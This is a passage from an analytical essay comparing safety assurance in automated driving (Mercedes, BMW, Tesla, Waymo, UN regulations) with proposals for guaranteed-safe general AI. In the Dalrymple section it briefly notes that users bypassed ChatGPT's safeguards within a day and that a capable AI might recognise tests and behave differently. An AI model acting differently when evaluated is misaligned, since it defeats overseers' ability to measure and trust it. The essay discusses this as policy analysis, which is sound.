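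The makers may not have had a car that could drive itself well at 130 km/h, or they may have had one but lacked the evidence or extra sensors to get it approved. Only in the second case would they have given up capability for safety guarantees. Mercedes-Benz representatives told WardsAuto that the company was putting its engineers to work on a future Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which suggests that the faster system was unfinished rather than awaiting approval.

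BMW's reason for excluding rain and cold is equally unclear. The regulation requires the system to adapt to bad weather and leaves the manufacturer to declare the conditions in which the system can operate. BMW may have judged that its sensors were not reliable enough in rain, or that proving their reliability would cost too much.

### Why Mercedes-Benz and BMW dropped them

Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in January 2026, a move it described as temporary. A press report reposted on Slashdot gives the company's reasons as middling demand and high production costs. The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is a supervised system. *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (electrive, 2026) reports that the company and its Chinese partner Momenta are deploying driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi, so Mercedes-Benz has not given up on cars that need no supervision.

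In February 2026, heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported that BMW would drop Personal Pilot L3 from the 7 Series in that spring's facelift, citing a German trade newspaper that had spoken to a company spokesperson. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low for Level 3 to be profitable, according to S&P Global (2026). He left open a return to Level 3 if a viable business model emerged.

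BMW is replacing Level 3 in the 7 Series with a supervised system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. According to BMWBlog, the same system is listed at €1,450 for the iX3 in Germany, about a quarter of the price of Personal Pilot L3.

S&P Global also points to limited usefulness and to systems that regularly switched themselves off, which disappointed customers. It reports that Stellantis, the owner of Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its own Level 3 system in 2025 because of high cost, limited consumer interest and "validation complexity". Validation complexity is the only reason from any of the three companies that refers directly to showing that a system is safe.

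### Whether buyers refused an assured product

One interpretation is that the cautious approach failed in the market. Regulators and carmakers produced a system safe enough for the driver to look away by restricting it to slow traffic in good weather. Customers would not pay for it when they could get a supervised system that worked on more roads for a quarter of the price, even though its maker promised much less. If this interpretation is right, an industry can give up capability for safety guarantees and then find that customers don't want the product.

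electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) supports this reading. It attributes to both companies the view that Level 3 is expensive and works in only a few situations. Some rough arithmetic with invented figures shows how the two problems compound each other. A driver who spends an hour a week in suitable traffic jams would use a €6,000 system for about 150 hours in three years, at €40 an hour. If it also worked at normal motorway speeds and the driver could use it for five hours a week, the cost would fall to €8 an hour.

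But the product may have failed for reasons that had little to do with assurance. Both companies sold it only on large, expensive cars, which limited the number of buyers. Drive Pilot used a laser sensor (lidar) from Luminar, which later went bankrupt. Many drivers may also care little about being able to look away from the road, in which case even an unrestricted system would have sold badly at that price. The companies themselves gave the reasons on record, and they would rather blame weak demand than admit that their engineers had fallen behind.

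Supervised systems work in more places than Level 3 systems but require the driver to keep watching, so they are not simply more capable. Level 3 systems offered more autonomy in fewer places, so buyers were choosing between two kinds of capability as well as between capability and assurance.

The two readings overlap on hardware. The high price was a cost of assurance if the companies needed lidar and backup sensors mainly to satisfy the approval authority, but a cost of the function if the car needed them anyway to drive without supervision. A breakdown of the €6,000 into sensors needed to drive, sensors added as backup, and testing would largely settle this, but neither company has published one.

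The companies also hold records that could show what customers thought of the system:

- **Use.** The cars could record how often the system was available and how often the driver turned it on. Heavy use on the rare occasions when it was available would point to the narrow range as the problem. If drivers ignored it even in suitable traffic, they did not much want to look away.
- **Renewals.** American customers who paid $2,500 a year knew from experience what the system could do. Their renewal rate would be better evidence than the number of first-time buyers, some of whom probably wanted a novelty.
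- **The move to 95 km/h.** Mercedes-Benz raised the top speed in Germany without changing what the driver was allowed to do. If orders jumped afterwards, the low speed had been putting people off. S&P Global observes that conditions and geography still constrained the system after the change, so a flat response would be less informative.

Public evidence suggests that the narrow operating range probably put buyers off, but it is much less clear that assurance was the reason for the narrow range, since later cars stayed well below the regulation's speed limit. The 130 km/h system that Mercedes-Benz is developing would better test whether the limits deterred buyers, provided that it costs about the same as Drive Pilot and works in ordinary weather. Demand for the new system would point to Drive Pilot's limits as the problem, but if buyers still preferred to save several thousand euros and watch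 the road, relaxing those limits would not have made Drive Pilot succeed.

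## Tesla and Waymo: large learned models in cars on the road

Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold, and then dropped, systems that drove unsupervised in slow motorway traffic. During the same period, the American companies Tesla and Waymo put much larger learned models on far more roads. Tesla sells software that drives in cities and on motorways while the owner supervises. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis without drivers in parts of several cities. Neither company can trace what its networks do back to written requirements, so neither product would exist if carmakers released only what they could guarantee.

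### One network from camera to steering wheel

Engineers have usually divided automated driving into stages. One program finds the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, another predicts how they will move, and others plan a path and turn it into steering and braking. Even if every stage is a neural network, a person can understand the information that passes between them. When the car fails to stop for a cyclist, engineers can check whether the first stage found the cyclist. They can also give that stage its own error limit and test it separately, as Hawkins did for stop signs.

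Tesla abandoned this division for city streets in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which reached customers in early 2024. According to the company's release notes, a single network trained end to end on millions of video clips replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code. End-to-end training adjusts all the network's parameters together to make the final output resemble good driving, so the numbers inside the network need not correspond to things like a cyclist or a lane.

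Engineers can remove a hand-written rule more easily than a habit a network has learned. Before the change, Tesla's software had a rule that let cars roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. In February 2022, after discussions with the US regulator NHTSA, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and switched the feature off. Because the rule was written in code, engineers could find it and remove it. A network that learns from human driving could pick up the same habit, because people often roll through stop signs, but there would be no line of code to delete. Engineers would have to change the training, produce a new network and check that it had not become worse at something else.

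A maker can train the same network to display the objects it detects, which helps with debugging. But the display and the steering are separate outputs, so the network could display a cyclist correctly while steering towards the cyclist. Salay and colleagues advise against end-to-end systems for this reason. A company that follows ISO/PAS 8800 may use one, but it needs an argument that the whole network is safe enough, and it cannot build that argument from evidence about the network's parts.

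### The driver as the safeguard

Tesla did not have to give any US authority such an argument before it released FSD. Under self-certification it only had to meet the federal safety standards, none of which specifies how well a driver-assistance system must recognise a red light. FSD is a Level 2 system on the SAE scale, so the driver remains responsible for the car.

Keeping the driver in charge makes mistakes by the network more tolerable. If the system makes *e* dangerous mistakes per kilometre and the driver corrects a share *c* of them, then

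crashes per kilometre = e × (1 − c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and the driver corrects 999 of every 1,000 mistakes. Together they would crash once per million kilometres, even though nobody would allow the network to drive alone.

But *c* depends on *e*. If a better network makes a mistake only every 10,000 km, a driver who has watched it do well for weeks may stop paying close attention. If the driver then corrects only 99 mistakes out of 100, the crash rate stays at one per million kilometres despite the better network. EASA's warning that a human in the loop is not enough also applies to cars, and most car owners have had far less training than pilots.

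Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that drivers are watching. US drivers have been able to take their hands off the wheel at any speed since 2024, and Tesla has recently relaxed its reminders, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, which relays a report by the electric-car site Electrek. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders in November 2025 that the company would soon in effect allow drivers to text while using FSD. Texting at the wheel is illegal in 49 states. Tesla was therefore relaxing the one safeguard that had made it acceptable to release a network whose safety nobody could fully assure.

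### What US investigators found

NHTSA's records show how regulation after sale has affected Tesla. Some entries concern Autopilot, an older and simpler system that mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from other vehicles.

| Date | Action | Finding or allegation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Recall of about 54,000 cars with FSD | The software rolled through some stop signs |
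| February 2023 | Recall of about 363,000 cars with FSD | Cars could go straight on from turn-only lanes, fail to stop fully at stop signs, or respond too little to changes in the speed limit |
| December 2023 | Recall of about 2 million cars with Autopilot | Controls might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers |
| April 2024 | NHTSA closes its Autopilot investigation and opens another into whether the recall worked | Foreseeable misuse had an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes |
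| October 2024 | Investigation of about 2.4 million cars with FSD | Four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian |
| October 2025 | Investigation of about 2.9 million cars with FSD | 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries |

Both FSD investigations were still under way in June 2026, according to a letter to transport ministers from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels group that campaigns for road safety. An open investigation does not establish a defect. NHTSA has also asked Tesla to explain some of its marketing claims, including a post by Musk about texting.

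In the three recalls, Tesla corrected the fault with a software update and kept selling the product. NHTSA objected to the car's behaviour and, with Autopilot, to how easily drivers could stop supervising the system. NHTSA has not asked Tesla to use a smaller network or return to separate stages.

When a driver and an automated system share control of a car, investigators can struggle to determine which of them caused a crash. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports on a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving. In other cases, the driver takes over a second before an impact that the system has made unavoidable. A count of crashes in which the system was on at the moment of impact would wrongly include the first kind of crash and miss the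 second.

### European approval under UN Regulation No. 171

Tesla needed approval before it could offer its system in Europe. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible. A separate rule, Regulation No. 157, covers systems that allow drivers to look away.

FSD did not fully fit the regulation. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* identifies the sensitive combination as hands-off driving with manoeuvres the system starts itself. Tesla therefore also used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, an exemption for new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The maker must explain the incompatibility, describe the measures that make the vehicle at least as safe as the rules would, and prove this with test results.

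The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, examined Tesla's FSD for more than 18 months and approved it on 10 April 2026, for use in the Netherlands only. RDW says a car with FSD "is not self-driving". Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over at once. If the sensors detect that a driver is persistently inattentive, the driver temporarily loses access to the system.

Most other countries could then either recognise the Dutch approval or wait for a vote by all EU members. In April, The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) reported that approval could extend to Germany, France and Italy within weeks. But Sweden wanted Tesla to remove a setting that lets the car exceed the speed limit, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, and France had similar worries about speed and attention. Germany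 thought the product's name was misleading. Tesla conceded much of this during the autumn, and RDW approved the changes.

| | As approved in April 2026 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla Assisted Driving |
| Highest setting above the speed limit | 50% | 10%, returning to zero each time the car starts |
| Hands | May be off the wheel | Must be on the wheel above 130 km/h |
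| Inattention | Warnings, then temporary loss of the system | Earlier warnings; distraction during a manoeuvre counts as a full violation |

Tesla Mag calculates in *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) that on a French motorway with a 130 km/h limit, the old setting would in theory have allowed 195 km/h, while the new one allows 143 km/h. RDW classed the new name and the speed cap as minor changes that left the approval valid.

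Twelve countries, including the Netherlands, had accepted Tesla's system by early December. Cook lists them in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* and notes that Italy, the latest, was the first large country to accept it. Together, the twelve have close to 30% of the EU's population.

The EU vote is due on 15 December 2026. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65% of the population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, once among the most vocal critics, will vote in favour, and Germany has also promised support. If the twelve countries also vote in favour, Tesla will have 14 members with about 62% of the population, so it still needs at least one more country.

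The system may change again before members decide whether to accept it. *Tesla Assisted Driving*, a German report by Jakobi from 2 December, cites a letter from the European Commission indicating that everyone involved still wants technical changes to resolve safety concerns. If members reject the system, the national approvals will lapse after six months. If they accept it, ETSC points out, EU law obliges the Commission to seek to bring Regulation No. 171 into line. What is now an exemption for one company could then apply to all of them as a rule.

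### The evidence for the Dutch approval

RDW based its case for approval on its own tests and Tesla's data. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements, and that the programme included 13,000 rides with customers and 4,500 test-track scenarios. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 of the authority's own test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing, including in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it.

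These tests assess the whole car and driver, so RDW did not need to know what any part of the network does. The weakness of the method is that the two groups of cars may have been driving in different conditions. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online summary of the company's evidence, separates crash rates by type of road, by period and by who or what was driving, but acknowledges limits on how far it can control for other differences.

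An invented example shows how much those differences could matter. Suppose cars crash once per million kilometres in easy conditions and five times in hard ones, whether FSD or a person is driving. If 90% of the kilometres driven with FSD are easy, its rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 crashes per million kilometres. If half of the kilometres driven manually are easy, the manual rate is 3. FSD's crash rate would then be less than half the manual rate, even though FSD had prevented no crashes.

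Experience since the approval is reassuring only about common problems. In June, RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It did not define a relevant incident or make clear whether the system was driving for all of that distance. If we take the statement at face value, the rule of three puts the rate of such incidents below one per 8 million kilometres, with 95% confidence. But Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion kilometres of driving, so we would expect only about 0.1 deaths over the same distance with average drivers. Even a system several times deadlier than average drivers would probably have caused no deaths over that distance.

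RDW's conclusion became more cautious. Its original explanation called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict monitoring, but its June explanation calls it "at least as safe". In between, Reuters questioned Tesla's safety claims and, ETSC notes, reported on 15 June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading data. RDW denies this and says its experts checked Tesla's statistics independently, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). Outsiders cannot determine who is right because RDW keeps commercially sensitive parts of the file confidential.

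ETSC also objects more broadly that the comparison sets too low a standard. It argues in its letter to ministers that independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assisted driving beyond that of the crash-avoidance equipment EU law already requires. A new Tesla with automatic emergency braking but no FSD would also have that equipment. RDW partly met this objection by using recent Teslas as the comparison, provided the conditions were similar. Cook also mentions tests in Belgium in which FSD drove too fast through 30 km/h zones and attempted illegal passes of cyclists. Such zones and cyclists are common in European cities, so a test programme of this size would probably have encountered these situations.

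RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. It also reviews changes before Tesla installs them, so European owners get new versions later than Americans do. RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable one to one, so the two markets do not provide a clean experiment. The known European conditions concern speed, driver attention, naming and updates. None of them limits the network's size or requires Tesla to explain the network. The speed cap hardly counts as capability given up for a safety guarantee, because it directly prevents dangerous driving and does not make the network easier to assure.

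### Waymo's learned driver and the checks around it

Waymo cannot rely on a driver to correct mistakes. Its remote staff can answer a car's request for guidance, such as which way to go around an obstruction, but they do not normally steer, so the system has to be safe by itself from moment to moment.

Waymo also depends on large learned models. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that the company adapts to driving, simulation and the evaluation of driving. One part quickly combines camera, radar and lidar data. Another, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle by the road. Waymo trains very large versions of these networks and uses them to teach smaller ones that can run in a car. The smaller networks may be less capable, but Waymo uses them because a car has limited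 computing power and must react quickly.

Waymo trains its networks together, as Tesla does, so errors in the final path can be used to adjust parameters all the way back to the sensors. Unlike Tesla's, Waymo's networks also produce explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which Waymo uses to check a proposed path before the car follows it. This check resembles the monitors in avionics, but it relies partly on learned components. If the networks overlook a pedestrian, checking the path against the list of detected objects will not reveal the danger. Separate sensors help because lidar can detect a solid object in the dark even if a camera network does not recognise it. The cars also have backup computers, brakes and steering.

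Waymo has experimented with an approach closer to Tesla's. *EMMA* (2024), a Waymo research paper, presents a model that turns camera images directly into a planned path. The model did well on standard tests, but it could process only a few images at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and required a lot of computation. Given these limits, Waymo did not clearly sacrifice capability for assurance by keeping the model out of its taxis.

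### A safety case instead of a proof

Waymo justifies driving without a human through a safety case. It set out the method in 2023, in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Favarò and colleagues. The claim at the top is that the system poses no unreasonable risk, which is weaker than a claim that it will never cause a crash. Beneath this, the company divides hazards into three layers:

- **Architecture.** Hardware and software can break, as when a sensor fails.
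- **Behaviour.** The car can drive badly with everything working.
- **Operation.** Things can go wrong in service, for instance when a passenger leaves a door open or emergency crews need to move the car.

For each layer, Waymo sets criteria that a new version must satisfy, and collects evidence from simulation, closed tracks and public roads. Managers then decide whether to release the version. Favarò and colleagues also ask for a justification of the criteria themselves, because passing a test means little if the test leaves out an important hazard.

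Waymo has published the method and some of the results, but not the complete safety case with all its evidence. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the argument has a sensible structure, but not whether every part is true. As with the Dutch approval, they must partly trust whoever has seen the file. In California, two state agencies must issue permits before Waymo can charge for driverless rides, and the permits specify where and under what conditions it may operate.

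Waymo expands one area at a time. By the end of 2025 it was carrying the public in parts of Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It opened motorway trips to the public only in November 2025, years after its first driverless rides. In each area it needs detailed maps, tests of local conditions, and staff to clean, charge and recover the cars. Waymo would need some of this even if safety were not a concern, but if it trusted its networks everywhere, it would not need to validate each new city before carrying passengers there.

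### Crash rates over 56.7 million miles

In its safety case, Waymo has to predict how its cars will perform, and the crash record shows whether the prediction was right. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) covers all of Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel through January 2025.

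The researchers took Waymo's crash data from federally required reports and its mileage from the company. They based the benchmark on police records of human drivers and adjusted it to match the places, road types and vehicle types in Waymo's service. They counted every crash involving a car, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
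|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections, with any reported injury | 96% | 87–99% |
| Between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76–98% |
| All types, with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39–99% |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. Waymo did not do significantly worse than the benchmark in any of the eleven types of crash.

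The interval for serious injuries is wide because such crashes are rare. If a benchmark predicts 13 crashes and only two happen, the reduction is 85%, but with so few crashes the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 98%. The distance driven was too short to show anything about deaths. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the rule of three to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than American drivers. At the death rate in that calculation, average drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles.

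Critics can question the benchmark because Waymo employees wrote the study, though the federal crash reports are public and others can repeat much of the analysis. They can also question its correction for minor crashes that people never report to the police. Kusano and colleagues raised the human injury rate to include these crashes, and too large a correction would make Waymo look safer by comparison than it is. Federal estimates are that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. Even if all of them were reported, the 96% reduction would fall only to about 94%, so the correction cannot explain the result.

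Other differences between Waymo's cars and the human benchmark are harder to adjust for. Waymo's cars are newer and better maintained than the average car, and some drive empty between trips, with no one on board to be injured. They can also stay off the roads in weather that human drivers have to cope with. And the benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether replacing ordinary trips with Waymo's would save lives, but it does not show that the system drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. All these differences together seem unlikely to explain the very large reductions at intersections, but they could more plausibly explain a 39% reduction in serious injuries, the lower end of the interval.

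### Gates, school buses and a child in Santa Monica

A good average can hide repeated failures in one kind of situation. In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles because their software could cause them to hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had been investigating such collisions, which caused no injuries. People know that a chain across an entrance means "stop", but software may miss this because the chain is thin and a road map may show the way as open.

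The failures with school buses were more serious. US drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo taxi drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin then reported about 20 violations in a few months. Waymo updated its software and then recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December, but the district reported several violations after the update. Nobody had been hurt, so a comparison of injury rates would not count these violations.

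In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the taxi had braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour, and that in its simulation an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation, partly into whether the taxi was driven cautiously enough for a street outside a school at drop-off time. Waymo's simulation doesn't address this because it starts the human driver at the taxi's speed, when a careful driver might already have been going slower.

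Both companies have therefore had to correct learned systems that were already carrying the public. Waymo owned its entire service and ran it in only a few cities, so it could update every car and restrict routes if necessary. This control is one advantage of a narrow operating area.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

The UN rules that UNECE's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 apply to systems like Waymo's, which perform all of the driving within their operating conditions. Unlike Regulation No. 157, they are not confined to lane keeping on motorways. The main requirements are:

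- **A safety management system.** The maker must have working procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life, and the authority audits them.
- **A safety case.** The maker must argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The general standard is the competent and careful driver of Regulation No. 157.
- **Tests.** The authority checks the claims on a track and on public roads.
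- **Monitoring in service.** The maker must collect data after approval and report safety problems.

The new rules do not prescribe a type of model, a maximum size or a set of sensors. A maker could in principle seek approval for an end-to-end network that uses only cameras, if it had enough evidence. Regulation No. 157 gave formulas for when a car must avoid another that cuts in. Such formulas can be written for a motorway lane, but not for every situation in a city. Under the new rules, the maker identifies the situations and the authority judges whether the list is good enough. This gives makers more freedom but makes approval less predictable, and two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same evidence.

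Before the new regulation takes effect, countries that belong to the relevant UN agreement have six months to object. Regulation No. 157 took effect about seven months after its adoption, and on the same timetable the new regulation would take effect in early 2027. The United States belongs to a different agreement, under which UNECE adopted a parallel global text. That text would apply in the United States only if NHTSA turned it into American rules.

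### What each company gives up

Tesla and Waymo both kept the large learned model and paid for it elsewhere.

| | Tesla in the United States | Tesla in Europe | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main costs | A driver who must watch constantly | The same, plus 18 months of testing, slower updates and limits on hands-off use | A limited area, more sensors and slow expansion |
| Evidence before release | The company's own tests | Tests by RDW and data from Tesla | The company's safety case, and state permits in California |
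| Who set the limits | Tesla | Tesla and the authorities | Mostly Waymo, partly the states |

It is difficult to call either Tesla's FSD or Waymo's service more capable. FSD requires supervision, a drawback that is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the price. An owner who uses FSD for an hour a day spends that hour watching the road, and someone who cannot drive gets no benefit from it. Waymo's passengers can sleep, but only on trips within the service area.

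Tesla and Waymo differ more clearly in their sensors. CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* notes that Tesla relies mainly on cameras, while most of its rivals use several kinds of sensor. Waymo's latest design, announced in 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. If the additional equipment cost $20,000, an invented figure, and lasted five years, a taxi working 12 hours a day would spread that cost over about 22,000 hours, at less than a dollar an hour. In a private car used for one hour a day, the same equipment would cost about $11 an hour. Waymo can therefore afford a protection that would be hard to sell to Tesla's customers, even if both companies worried equally about safety.

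Lidar also improves the car's perception, so its price is only partly a cost of assurance. Similarly, Tesla may require a driver to supervise FSD because it cannot yet show that FSD is safe alone, or because FSD is not safe alone. Tesla gives up a capability it has only in the first case. The open investigations into how FSD handles red lights and poor visibility suggest that the second is at least part of the reason.

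When Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, its customers no longer supervised the cars. Tesla put an employee in the passenger seat to do that and limited the cars to part of the city, much as Waymo does.

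## Arguments over applying the precedent to general AI systems

Tesla and Waymo kept their large models and limited how people could use them. People can use general-purpose models for almost any task, from writing software to answering medical questions. Some researchers think the developers of these models should accept limits too, citing aviation as an industry that did so and became very safe.

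### Why aviation companies hold back

People often predict that competition will push AI developers into neglecting safety. Will Hunt, a policy researcher, interviewed practitioners in aviation for a 2020 report from the University of California, Berkeley, and found little evidence of this there. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, sets out the findings, which amount to roughly this argument:

1. A serious accident costs a manufacturer fines, contracts and reputation, and it scares passengers away from the whole industry.
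2. Companies therefore gain little by undercutting each other on safety.
3. Nobody has settled how to show that a learned system is safe.
4. So companies start with uses where a failure does little harm, such as predicting maintenance or planning routes, and leave flight control for later.

Other industries where safety matters could build up their standards in the same order. Gupta illustrates the second premise with an Airbus advertisement that implied its aircraft were safer than Boeing's. Many airlines objected, and Airbus withdrew it.

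Hunt's argument concerns the order in which companies adopt AI. It doesn't imply that airlines fly with less accurate systems than they could have. Hunt also doesn't think that holding back always improves safety. In Fortune (2020), Hunt describes a project at NATS, which runs air traffic control in Britain, to use cameras to tell controllers when an aircraft has cleared the runway. The project's leader said that the biggest obstacle was the lack of any rules to design to. Companies were reluctant to invest before they knew what regulators would require, and Hunt warned that writing the rules could take years or even decades. Six years later the SAE and EUROCAE standard is still a draft, so the warning was reasonable. Some of aviation's restraint has therefore come from waiting for rules, and waiting doesn't itself improve safety.

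### From certification to guarantees

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, draw a more demanding conclusion from aviation:

1. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass exceptionally strict safety certification.
2. Some AI systems will soon be at least as critical to safety.
3. Those systems should meet standards at least as strict, and their developers should have to prove that they do.
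4. Testing alone cannot provide enough confidence.
5. Developers therefore need to supply a quantitative guarantee.

They support the fourth premise by pointing out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

The proposed guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system or its outputs against the specification and produces a certificate that outsiders can inspect. The AI system can remain opaque, as the networks do in the hybrid ACAS Xu design, where engineers check them against a table without having to understand them.

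The aviation analogy is not enough to get from the third premise to the conclusion. Authorities approve even Level A software largely on evidence of a disciplined process, so a standard as strict as aviation's would not require a proof of safe behaviour, or even a measured failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for more than aviation does. They have a reason, since people deliberately try to make chatbots misbehave, whereas pilots do not try to make autopilots misbehave. But the case for guarantees then rests on how AI differs from aviation, and the aviation precedent supports only the more modest claim that developers should bear the burden of proof.

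A guarantee of this kind is also only as good as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan that is provably safe over *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the system takes one step per second and ε is one in a million. Over an hour, or 3,600 steps, the proof still leaves up to a 0.36% chance of failure. To reach aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, ε would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹³. By the rule of three, no practical amount of testing could show that it is. An engineer might be able to argue from well-established physics that ε is that small, but hardly if the world model includes people.

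Dalrymple and colleagues expect guaranteed systems to remain competitive, so they do not ask society to accept weaker AI. They reason that developers could reuse the specifications and verification tools, whereas a thorough set of tests takes as much work again for every new model. This "safety tax" tempts companies to cut corners. The ACAS Xu research offers some support, since engineers can run the same check on any new network. But they can do so because somebody had already built the table, and for most tasks, building the equivalent would be most of the work.

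### Whether a proof can reach the open world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone could build that part for the dangers that matter most. Engineers used formal verification to prove that the software on the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Similarly, makers of self-driving cars verify parts of the software, but none has proved that its car won't crash.

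One disputed example is a machine that makes DNA to order and provably cannot make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single very simple cell's life. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that nobody had proposed such a simulation. The machine would only need to refuse any sequence missing from a list that a safety board had approved. This is much easier to prove, but safety would then depend on the board's judgement, and researchers could not make a useful new sequence until the board had approved it.

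Nora Ammann, another co-author, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model does not have to be exact as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, it might put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. For DNA, Ammann suggests rejecting any sequence that codes for a protein that could help a virus enter a human cell. She acknowledges that this would also block some helpful gene therapies. She therefore accepts losing some capability in exchange for a safety guarantee, because the method cannot tell these useful products apart from dangerous ones.

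Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software researcher who develops testing tools, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because a developer would still have to convince people that the world model matches the world. He thinks the effort would be better spent studying the threats directly. He also argues that conventional verified software cannot compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. In a comment on Ammann's post, he complains that advocates describe well-understood, closed settings when discussing whether guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when explaining why guarantees are needed.

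Ammann concedes part of this. She does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because ordinary language is so open-ended that "formally specifying safety seems intractable". She recommends it for things like electricity grids and supply chains, and hopes that many narrow applications will add up to something fairly general. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work could be done under such limits. That fraction determines how much capability the proposal gives up. The loss could be very large, because most people use general-purpose models through ordinary language.

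They also disagree about monitoring. Ammann wants a monitor to compare the world model's predictions with what actually happens, and to switch to a simpler controller when they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but says they would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This seems a little unfair, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, which is what the monitor checks. Conventional avionics uses monitors similarly. But switching controllers works only if there is a safe state to return to, as when a backup controller steadies a power grid. It would not help after a model has given someone dangerous instructions, because they can't be taken back.

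The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding research on guarantees of this kind, at first under Dalrymple. It planned to pay a team to develop a general-purpose method for making frontier AI safe in this way, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists that part of the programme as cancelled. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple says he quickly agreed to stop once he realised it was an option. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* sets out the revised plan, which is to build tools that let AI agents produce formally verified software and other products in large quantities, with cybersecurity as the main demonstration. ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI. Although the new toolkit is in some respects broader than the old one, the programme has moved towards software, where a specification is easier to write, and away from the general system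 that the aviation analogy was supposed to justify.

### Arguments that promise less than proof

Absolute safety may be impossible for a general system. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and artificial general intelligence as a system that always matches or exceeds human capability. They prove that under these strict definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. Nothing in aviation meets such a definition of safety either. Aviation regulators tolerate one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so the result doesn't rule out aviation-style assurance for AI.

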